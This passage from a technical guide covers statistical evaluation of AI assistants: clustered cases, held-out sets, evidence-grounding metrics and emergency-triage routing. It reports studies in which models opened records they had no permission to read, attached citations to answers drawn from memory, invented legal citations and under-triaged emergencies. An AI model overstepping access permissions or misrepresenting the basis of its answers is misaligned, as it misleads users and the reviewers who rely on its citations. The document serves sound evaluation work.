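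A newer approach measures a failure's rate where it is common and extrapolates to where it is rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further. In the paper's experiments, 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output scores until failures become frequent, counts them, and extrapolates from the counts to the original rate. It requires access to those scores, which a customer of a commercial model may not have, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the extrapolation.

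### Cases that are not independent

An assistant that misreads a patient's record may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one record provide less information than five independent cases. Such a group of related cases is called a cluster. The design effect, which measures the effect of clustering, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Suppose a test has 300 cases, five from each of 60 patients, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 300 cases provide about as much information as 136 independent ones.

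Qiu measured how sharing templates among test problems affects the precision of a score, using school maths problems generated by changing the names and numbers in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

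The correlation was about 0.74 for these templates but typically 0.03 for software projects in SWE-bench Verified, so a team has to estimate it from its own data. Standard corrections also need many clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. When the test had fewer clusters, Qiu got better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier results.

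A test with no failures provides no estimate of the correlation, so it is safest to count patients rather than cases. If none of the 60 patients has a failure, the upper bound is about 5%, whether the test has one case per patient or five. Drawing only one case from each patient or client is simpler still.

Repeated runs of one case also form a cluster. They help establish how the assistant usually handles that case. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times each on the model Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run disagreed with the majority result 7.5% of the time. But each additional run helps less. In Miller's example, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions happen to be in the test. The team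 should therefore average the runs of each case first, then compute the uncertainty across cases.

Paraphrases also need to be grouped by question when estimating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

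*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that a test score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from sampling the questions. A release decision concerns future callers, so the packet should report generalized accuracy. NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate statistical model that gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

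### Tuning cases and held-out cases

The final measurement needs held-out cases, which nobody has used to make choices about the assistant. A team improves an assistant by trying changes and keeping those that seem to work, but some of them score well only by chance. Suppose the team tries ten sets of instructions on 100 cases, and all ten have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 95% on average.

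Chatrath and colleagues held out half of their audits for testing. Under their rule, the team freezes the instructions, thresholds and routing rules before it looks at any held-out result. If the assistant fails and the team changes anything, the team must use new cases for the next test. A team that expects to need several attempts should reserve several sets of cases from the start.

The split between tuning and held-out cases should keep related cases together. Qiu at first divided the maths templates at random within each difficulty level. Nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions behind the tuning templates then also appeared in the held-out set, in easier or harder versions. The leak barely changed the main results there, but an assistant tuned on one version of a question could score well on another without being better in general. For the same reason, all the calls from one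 client should go in the same set.

Many teams also keep a regression set, a fixed group of cases that they rerun after every change to catch new faults. Maiorano takes such a set from the test data and freezes it. Once a team has fixed the failures it finds there, the score on those cases no longer estimates performance on new cases, so the regression set can't also serve as held-out data.

### Testing many measures at once

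A packet may contain 20 measures, each with a 5% risk that a bad assistant passes by luck. The overall risk depends on the decision rule.

If the assistant must clear every floor, adding floors does not raise the risk of a wrong release, but it makes a good assistant more likely to be rejected. An assistant that truly falls short on one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing it, and it has to pass the others too. An assistant with a 90% chance of clearing each of ten floors has only a 35% chance of clearing all ten, if the results are independent. A team can reject fewer good assistants by setting floors only for the measures that matter and by testing more cases.

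If the team instead searches the results for any measure that passed, it can easily find one that passed by luck. When 20 independent measures all truly fall short, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. The same problem arises when a team tests ten versions and releases whichever one passes. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false pass by the number of chances. With ten versions, each needs 99.5% confidence, so showing that a version's failure rate is below the 1% limit takes 528 cases without a failure instead of 299. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses less strict corrections and applies them to every comparison, including ones the user might not have reported.

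A team can also name a few primary measures in advance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects for multiple testing across its primary analyses and labels the others exploratory. A team can use an exploratory result in a packet to decide what to test next, but should not use it to justify a release.

### How test sets go wrong

Experts tend to write tidy cases, with one clear question and all the necessary facts, whereas real callers ramble, ask two things at once and leave out important details such as dates. NAAIMES recommends test conditions close to real use. To check this, a team can compare its cases with a random sample of logs for length, missing facts and number of questions. The team also shouldn't rely on experts to know which cases are hard for the assistant. When NIST estimated how difficult the questions in a science benchmark were for 22 language models,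 its estimates correlated only weakly with the question writers' difficulty ratings.

A model's training text may include public test questions and their answers, so it can score higher on these than on new questions. Commey recommends using private cases or material written after the model's training ended, and checking whether the model can reproduce test items word for word. A team can also leak test cases by copying them into the assistant's instructions as examples.

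If two qualified experts write different reference answers and the team keeps only one, it will count some defensible responses as errors. Removing the disputed cases makes the test easier, since they are probably among the hardest. It is better to accept either answer, or to include the uncertainty in the reference, as in the hospital audits, where "medically ambiguous" can be the correct verdict. A question that every strong model gets wrong is also worth rechecking, because the reference answer may be wrong. NIST suggests using its difficulty estimates to find such questions.

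Synthetic cases, written by a program or a language model, can share the assistant's blind spots. If a model lacks information about a benefit's exception for seasonal workers, it will not write a case about that exception, and the test will never put that question to an assistant built on the same model. Matching the real mix of topics does not solve this. Maiorano's 4,000 template-generated support tickets matched the planned mix perfectly but varied very little in wording. Maiorano uses synthetic tickets to catch faults introduced between versions, not to replace real data.

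## Measuring whether answers rest on evidence

Once the test cases exist, the team can measure whether answers rest on evidence. Graders check each claim separately, because one answer may contain ten statements, only some of which the documents support.

### From one answer to a set of rates

The first step is to split the answer into claims, which are statements that someone could check, such as "you have 30 days to appeal". Greetings and headings do not count. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call a claim consequential if changing its truth would plausibly change what the user does, as a claim about a deadline or a right might. A team with little time for grading can grade consequential claims first.

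Next, the grader finds the source the assistant gave for each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed 14 language models to answer clinical questions with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. They assigned each quote to the sentence before it, and a program checked whether the quote appeared in the cited section.

The grader then reads the claim beside the passage and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does not address it. Graders should set aside their own knowledge, since a true claim can still lack support from the passage. Graders also need a label for partial support. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

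Language models often grade whether the cited evidence supports an answer, and they can mistake a shared topic for support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found that models caught nearly all citations to the wrong court case. In court opinions, however, they caught only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case.

The last step is to count how many claims have citations and how many of those the cited passages support. Suppose a benefits assistant gives an answer with 10 claims, 8 of which have a citation. The cited passages support 6 of those 8 claims, contradict 1 and do not address 1.

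| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support rate | Supported claims divided by all claims | 6/10 = 60% |
| Citation precision | Supported claims divided by claims with a citation | 6/8 = 75% |
| Citation rate | Claims with a citation divided by all claims | 8/10 = 80% |

The claim support rate is the product of the other two (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). If the assistant dropped its two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the support rate would stay at 60%. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *LegalCiteTrust*, which tested systems that write Chinese legal research reports. The legal assistant Farui scored highest for trustworthy citations (0.91 out of 1) and lowest for the amount of legal authority it supplied (0.03).

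Published work does not use these names consistently, so the packet should state the numerator and denominator of each metric. Zhang and colleagues' "claim support rate" excludes claims without a genuine quote, which makes it closer to citation precision. GPT-4.1-mini scored 36% on that measure, but its quotes fully supported only 13% of all its claims.

A low support rate can have several causes, including incomplete quoting and invented details. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37%. When the researchers had a language model search the guideline sections Opus had read for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. Most of the missing evidence was therefore available, but Opus had quoted too little of it. Better quoting instructions would address that problem, whereas invented details call for a change in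 how the assistant drafts its answers.

Pooling the claims from all answers gives long answers more weight and hides how many callers receive at least one unsupported claim. If 95% of claims have support and failures are independent, only about 60% of ten-claim answers have support for every claim (0.95¹⁰). The packet should report both the share of supported claims and the share of fully supported answers. Because claims in the same answer form a cluster, the team should base its uncertainty estimate on the number of answers. When the assistant abstains for lack of evidence and makes no claims, the answer has no support rate and should be counted under failure handling.

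### Whether the search found everything

Completeness of retrieval is the share of necessary passages that the search found. If a caller's question requires four rules and the search returns three, completeness is 75%. The claim support rate covers only what the answer says, so the grader finds the missing rule by comparing the search results with the required evidence in the case's reference.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested several research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law had a particular provision. Lexis+ AI identified 29% of the provisions in the reference, and 69% of those it reported were in the reference. Westlaw AI identified 91%, but only half of those it reported were in the reference. Answering yes to every question would have identified 100% with the same precision as Westlaw AI, so completeness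 should be measured together with precision. These figures are based on final answers, so they don't separate failed searches from misreadings of the law.

The reference can be incomplete. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling the one used here, and they listed ten states with self-employment assistance, which lets people start a business while receiving unemployment benefits. STARA, a tool that some of the same researchers helped build, found nine of those states and five others, and the researchers confirmed those five in the statutes. The attorneys' list therefore included ten of the 15 states, or 67%.

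After the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors in this way, its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not do the same for the two commercial tools, so the 92% is not comparable with those tools' scores. A team that finds a passage missing from its reference should read the passage before counting an error, and do so for every system it compares.

Searching more sources can also make citations worse. When Li and colleagues added court cases to the statutes a model could search, its score for legal authority rose from 0.34 to 0.49. But its score for trustworthy citations fell from 0.80 to 0.74, as having more evidence also gave the model more opportunities to misuse it.

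### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer's correctness can vary independently of how well evidence supports it. Suppose the agency cut its appeal deadline from 60 days to 30 last month, and a caller asks how long they have to appeal.

| | Supported by the cited source | Not supported by the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "30 days", citing the revised rule | "30 days", citing a page about office hours |
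| Incorrect | "60 days", citing the old rule | "60 days", citing the revised rule |

An incorrect answer is hard to catch when the cited source supports it. If the search missed the revised rule, the assistant can repeat the old one and still get a claim support rate of 100%. A reviewer who follows the citation will find the 60 days there. Measuring completeness of retrieval reveals the failure if the reference names the revised rule.

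A source can also be current but not apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but a neighbouring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days would cite a real, relevant rule but be wrong for this person. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case with each claim, and labelling sources that do not apply separately.

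*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the user's situation. Li and colleagues score legal citations for existence, faithful description and applicability, then multiply the three scores. A real and accurately described source therefore scores zero if it is irrelevant to the claim.

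A correct answer that lacks support does not harm the caller, but a reviewer cannot verify it from its citation, and the model may have produced it from memory. That memory does not change when the agency edits its rule book, so the assistant could keep giving the old deadline after a revision changes it.

An answer's accuracy and its grounding in cited sources can be almost unrelated in practice. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used more than 3,000 health questions to examine the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They scored each overview's accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians, and checked its statements against the cited pages. The correlation between that score and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. A team therefore can't use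 a test of either accuracy or grounding to establish the other.

### Agreement with a source and use of it

A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use the passage to produce the claim. The model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that agrees. A grader who compares the claim with the passage will mark the citation as correct.

One way to test whether an answer rests on the retrieved passages is to change them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had used the passages. If it kept the original value, the model had answered from memory.

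Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Among the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still had a citation. A standard automatic support checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claims apart.

How often a model keeps its own date depends on how far the altered date is from the true one. One model kept its own date in 4.6% of cases when the change was two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century. Ignoring an absurd date may be sensible. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered date and the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong, which reviewers of a high-stakes assistant would want to see.

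In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) instead edited a passage the model had not cited. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about the actor. They appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary. For the untrained baseline model, this happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on one based on other web pages.

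Such a test needs a control. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited them every time without the planted words, so the planted words did not raise the rate. The main test had a control rate of zero, so its result is sound and shows that a few matching words can attract a citation. It is weaker evidence that the original citations were unfaithful, because the edited passage contained part of the answer.

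A benefits team can run the first kind of test on a copy of its rule book by changing the appeal deadline from 30 days to 25 and asking the assistant the same questions about appeals again. If some answers still give 30 days, the assistant may also give callers outdated information after the next real rule change.

### What the assistant retrieved before it answered

A less intrusive method is to read the trajectory, the recorded sequence of searches, opened documents and tool calls that led to an answer. For each test case, the team lists the documents the assistant must open and those it may not use, and a program compares the list with the record. If the assistant stated the appeal deadline without ever opening the appeals rule, the claim fails even if the deadline is right. The record can't prove that the assistant used a document it opened, so the altered rule book remains useful.

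*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies this approach to assistants that search a company's records. A program, without a model judge, gives each run two scores from 0 to 1. The answer score measures whether the final answer matches the reference, and the trajectory score measures whether the assistant followed a valid path to it. Flynt divided 96 questions about a simulated company into three tracks and tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them.

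| Track | What the assistant must establish | Answer score | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether a person could have known something on a given date, with the access they had | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a later event depended on an earlier one | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Silence | Whether something really did not happen, after looking in all the places where it would appear | 0.36 | 0.42 |

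The trajectory scores are higher in every track, so the model often did part of the search properly and still reached the wrong answer. A packet that reported only trajectory scores would overstate the model's performance. Access to the records did not reliably help. Without any documents, the model scored 0.49 on Silence and 0.22 on Counterfactual, higher than it did with them.

In one Silence case, the question was whether anyone had created a certain page in the company's internal wiki. The model answered no, but the page existed and the model had never opened it. Two other language models, given only the question and the response, rated it 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave it 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory. Silence weights the two at 30% and 70%, for a combined score of 0.191.

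This case is weaker evidence for trajectory checks than it seems, because the two judges had no reference answer, and comparing the model's answer with one would have exposed the error. Flynt's other two worked examples also end in wrong answers, so none of the three shows a right answer reached by an invalid path, which would be more worrying. The record does help with diagnosis, since it shows that the wiki error began with a document the model never opened.

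It can also reveal breaches that no answer would show. In the Perspective example, the model opened meeting transcripts that the employee had no permission to read, and the program logged seven violations. GroundEval multiplies the combined score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations, so a rate of 25% removes 44% of the score. For a benefits assistant that could open another caller's file, requiring zero violations would be safer, because a good answer can't make up for such a breach.

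The method works only if the assistant's software exposes its searches and tool calls. A document pasted into the assistant's instructions does not appear in the record. The list of required documents also needs human review, because GroundEval drafts it from an observed run, which may have skipped something important.

### How well grounded an answer looks

Asking people for an overall impression of grounding takes less effort than counting claims but gives less reliable results. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues at Howard University collected 240 language-model responses to decision-support prompts. Many of the scenarios were naval, such as deciding whether an approaching object was a ship. Three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

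Grounding transparency, meaning how clearly a response indicates its sources, assumptions or basis, averaged 2.43, but plausibility, actionability and two other dimensions of quality each averaged between 3.4 and 4.2. About 15% of the responses combined high surface quality with low grounding. A reader who judged these responses by their clarity and confidence would have trusted them too much.

The raters agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across the six dimensions and was 0.13 for grounding transparency. Nias and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real ambiguity in the responses and note that the raters overlapped unevenly. The difference between the averages is large enough to take seriously, but the 15% figure is much less reliable because it depends on the scores of individual responses.

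The rating also covers only whether a response shows a basis for what it says, so a response full of invented references could score 5. Claim-level grading is narrower, and people do it more consistently. When two of the Zhang et al. authors independently labelled whether 70 claims were supported, their agreement was 0.85 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa).

### Error rates in medicine and law

Several studies since 2025 have measured how often language models cite medical sources that don't support their claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a checker called SourceCheckup and applied it to seven models. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the papers that three newer models cited when answering open research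 questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers existed, but many did not support the claims they were cited for.

| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup, April 2025 | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | About 30% unsupported |
| *OpenBioRQ*, June 2026 | Citations to papers that exist | 63% without full support, including 11% to 16% with none |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | All claims by each of 14 models | 22% to 87% not fully supported by quotes |
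| Agnoli and colleagues, October 2026 | Cited statements in Google's health overviews | About 43% unsupported |

These figures do not form a trend, because the tests counted different things and differed in strictness. Zhang and colleagues, for example, required a short quote to prove every detail of a claim, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on a cited page. Even within one test, the result depends on which statements are counted. A further fifth of all the statements in Google's overviews were factual but uncited. With those included, only about 40% of the factual statements that the researchers could check had support.

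Agnoli and colleagues' estimate is also uncertain. Their automatic checker was stricter than people, and after correction the unsupported share could be between 31% and 55%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews lacked citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

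In law, the best-known figures come from a study published in 2025 that tested products from 2024. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or misused a real source. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The makers of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw both released newer assistants in 2025, so these rates may not describe what lawyers use now.

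Newer evidence does not show that the problem has gone away. In Afane and colleagues' March 2026 test, Westlaw AI answered 42% of the questions wrongly and Lexis+ AI 36%, measured against the uncorrected reference. These are error rates for one difficult body of law, so they can't be compared with the earlier percentages. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which citation hallucinations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

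The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 1,264 court matters involving AI hallucinations from 2026 alone. These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI. In Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the best automatic checking system, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors planted in legal briefs. Its F1 score was only 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

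## Measuring whether each request takes the right path

An answer can be fully supported by its sources and still fail a caller who needed to speak to a person. To measure routing, a team compares the path the assistant chose for each test case with the correct one.

### The routing table

The team starts with a short, fixed list of paths, ordered by urgency where possible. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) tested routers that choose among four paths and output a small record with the choice, a confidence value and a brief reason. It scored the choice and the record's format separately, because a correct choice in a malformed record can still stop the software that acts on it.

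Experts then label the right path for each case before anyone sees the assistant's choices, though they will not always agree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 psychiatric cases on a four-level scale of urgency. On average, two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, and they agreed less on cases of intermediate urgency. For 48 cases the ratings straddled two neighbouring levels, and in one analysis the researchers accepted either level as correct.

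Suppose a benefits phone line has three paths: an automated answer, a same-day callback from staff, and an immediate transfer to a person. The agency tests two routers, X and Y, on 200 calls.

| Right path | Calls | X: answer | X: callback | X: person | Y: answer | Y: callback | Y: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 100 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Callback | 60 | 4 | 46 | 10 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
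| Person | 40 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 6 | 10 | 24 |

Each router chose the right path for 164 calls, so both are 82% accurate. Three other rates separate them.

| Measure | Definition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on urgent cases | Urgent calls sent to a person at once, divided by all urgent calls | 38/40 = 95% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Under-triage rate | Calls sent to a less urgent path than they needed, divided by all calls that had a less urgent path | 6/100 = 6% | 30/100 = 30% |
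| Over-triage rate | Calls sent to a more urgent path than they needed, divided by all calls that had a more urgent path | 30/160 = 19% | 6/160 = 4% |

The packet should define what counts as catching an urgent case. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) distinguishes strict recall, which requires the most urgent path, from lenient recall, which accepts any path except the least urgent. Router Y's strict recall is 60% and its lenient recall is 85%, because it sent ten urgent callers to a callback instead of the most urgent path.

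### Pricing the errors

To compare the routers by cost, the agency assigns a cost to every cell of the table. Gabriel and Olawuyi published such costs for Nigerian clinics that must decide whether to treat a patient on the spot, refer them the same day or refer them immediately. Here are their costs, applied to the phone line.

| Right path | Chose answer | Chose callback | Chose person |
|---|---|---|---|
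| Answer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Callback | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Person | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Multiplying each count by its price gives a total of 86 for X and 278 for Y, or 0.43 and 1.39 per call.

These totals apply to a test in which 20% of callers needed a person at once. Suppose that in real use 94% of callers need an automated answer, 5% a callback and 1% a person. After reweighting, X has an average penalty of 0.32 per call and Y only 0.15, so the ranking reverses. In 1,000 such calls, X would over-triage about 157 more callers than Y and under-triage about 12 fewer. If all errors in the same direction are equally bad, X is the better choice only if preventing one under-triaged call is worth about 13 over-triaged ones. A manager can judge that trade-off more easily than whether 20 is the right penalty for a missed emergency.

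The penalties assigned to errors can also favour a router that nobody would want. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a clinical AI platform, compared three models and some simple rules under three sets of penalties, and a different option came first each time. When the penalty was very high for missed emergencies and low for needless referrals, a rule that referred every patient immediately came first. The packet should therefore report recall and over-triage alongside any penalty total.

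An agency that can't agree on numerical weights for the errors can rank them by severity and compare the worst ones first. Router Y gave an automated answer to six callers who needed a person immediately, while Router X made no such errors. This comparison favours X, but it ignores how many staff X would need.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of routing in medicine is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The test ran from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health.

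The study used 30 scenarios from 21 medical domains, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 case descriptions appeared under 16 conditions, giving 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, any comment from someone else about the symptoms, and any barrier to getting care. Three physicians independently assigned the right level of urgency, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.90). Half the cases had one right level, and the other half, the edge cases, had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

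The table shows the results for the vignettes with one right level.

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Errors were concentrated in the most and least urgent cases. The paper's abstract gives 48% and 52% for emergencies, worded as if both were failure rates. The supplementary tables show that 48% is the accuracy (31 of 64 responses) and 52% is the under-triage rate (33 of 64). The two add up to 100% because no path is more urgent than the emergency department, so every error was under-triage. The abstract's 35% for non-urgent cases is also an accuracy, so the error rate there was 65%.

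The 52% comes from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate is 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers included, so neither estimates the rate for emergencies in general. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed most results, so the 960 responses were not independent tests.

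The study still shows why a team should score the path separately from the text. In an asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In some ketoacidosis cases, it named the condition and gave the same advice. A grader who checked only whether the text identified the danger would have passed these answers.

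Comments from family or friends playing down the symptoms made the advice less stable. In the edge cases, the recommendation departed from its usual level in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without one. But only 21 of the 40 departures were toward less urgent care, so the evidence that such comments delay care is weak. In cases with one correct urgency level, the comments had no significant effect on under-triage. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out important effects.

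The researchers also checked whether a banner with a crisis line's number appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. A benefits team could run a similar test by adding harmless details to a crisis call and checking that the caller still reaches a person.

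### Objections and retests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company's reasoning is that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the study used a single message. The prompt told the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that real users would supply less complete information, so errors could be more common in use. Ranji's commentary on the study, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also discusses a randomised study in which accuracy fell when members of the public supplied the information. Conversation therefore does not necessarily improve routing.

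In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models in four formats. The emergency column covers the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 82% | 17% |
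| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. Many free-text answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models that graded the answers scored such advice as "within 24–48 hours". It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the grading and how much from the advice itself, because the tested models wrote a new answer in each format. The percentages are also rough because there were only four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four in its plain version.

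A team should test routing in the format the assistant will use and decide in advance how to score conditional advice. Scoring is easier when the path is an action. For example, the team can check a phone assistant's log to see whether it transferred the call. If the assistant can ask questions, the test cases need scripted replies.

Other tests suggest that much of the problem is where a system sets its threshold for urgent care. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is r times as harmful as a needless referral, a router minimises expected harm by referring every patient whose probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). If r is 10, the threshold is about 9%.

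All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, ranked the patients well by urgency. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and had a false-alarm rate of about 10%, meaning it sent that share of other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. They could not repeat this test on ChatGPT Health because the version from the original study was no longer accessible. The threshold for sending patients to the emergency department did not explain the whole gap, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could be caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same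 false-alarm rate.

The balance between under-triage and over-triage differs between products and kinds of case. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a search-based assistant for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68% of the cases that could stay at home. It also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, which the researchers counted separately. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all errors were over-triage. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. A packet should therefore show a router's urgent recall and over-triage at several thresholds, so that the manager can see how much over-triage a safer setting would add.

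### Why routers fail

Some routers choose a path from surface flags, such as keywords or menu choices, rather than from the purpose of the request. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 tasks, each requiring one of four actions. The flags agreed with the description in 16 tasks and were missing or misleading in the other 10.

| Router | Flags agree (16) | Flags missing or misleading (10) | All (26) |
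|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same path | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Flags and keywords | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Simple word matching on the description | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The experiment shows that a router can have this blind spot, but not how often it matters. The researchers labelled the tasks themselves and designed the ten difficult ones to defeat flags. With only ten tasks, a router that scores 0% could have a true accuracy as high as 28%, and one that scores 100% could have a true accuracy as low as 72%. The word-matching result still shows that the tasks were easy for any router that used the description.

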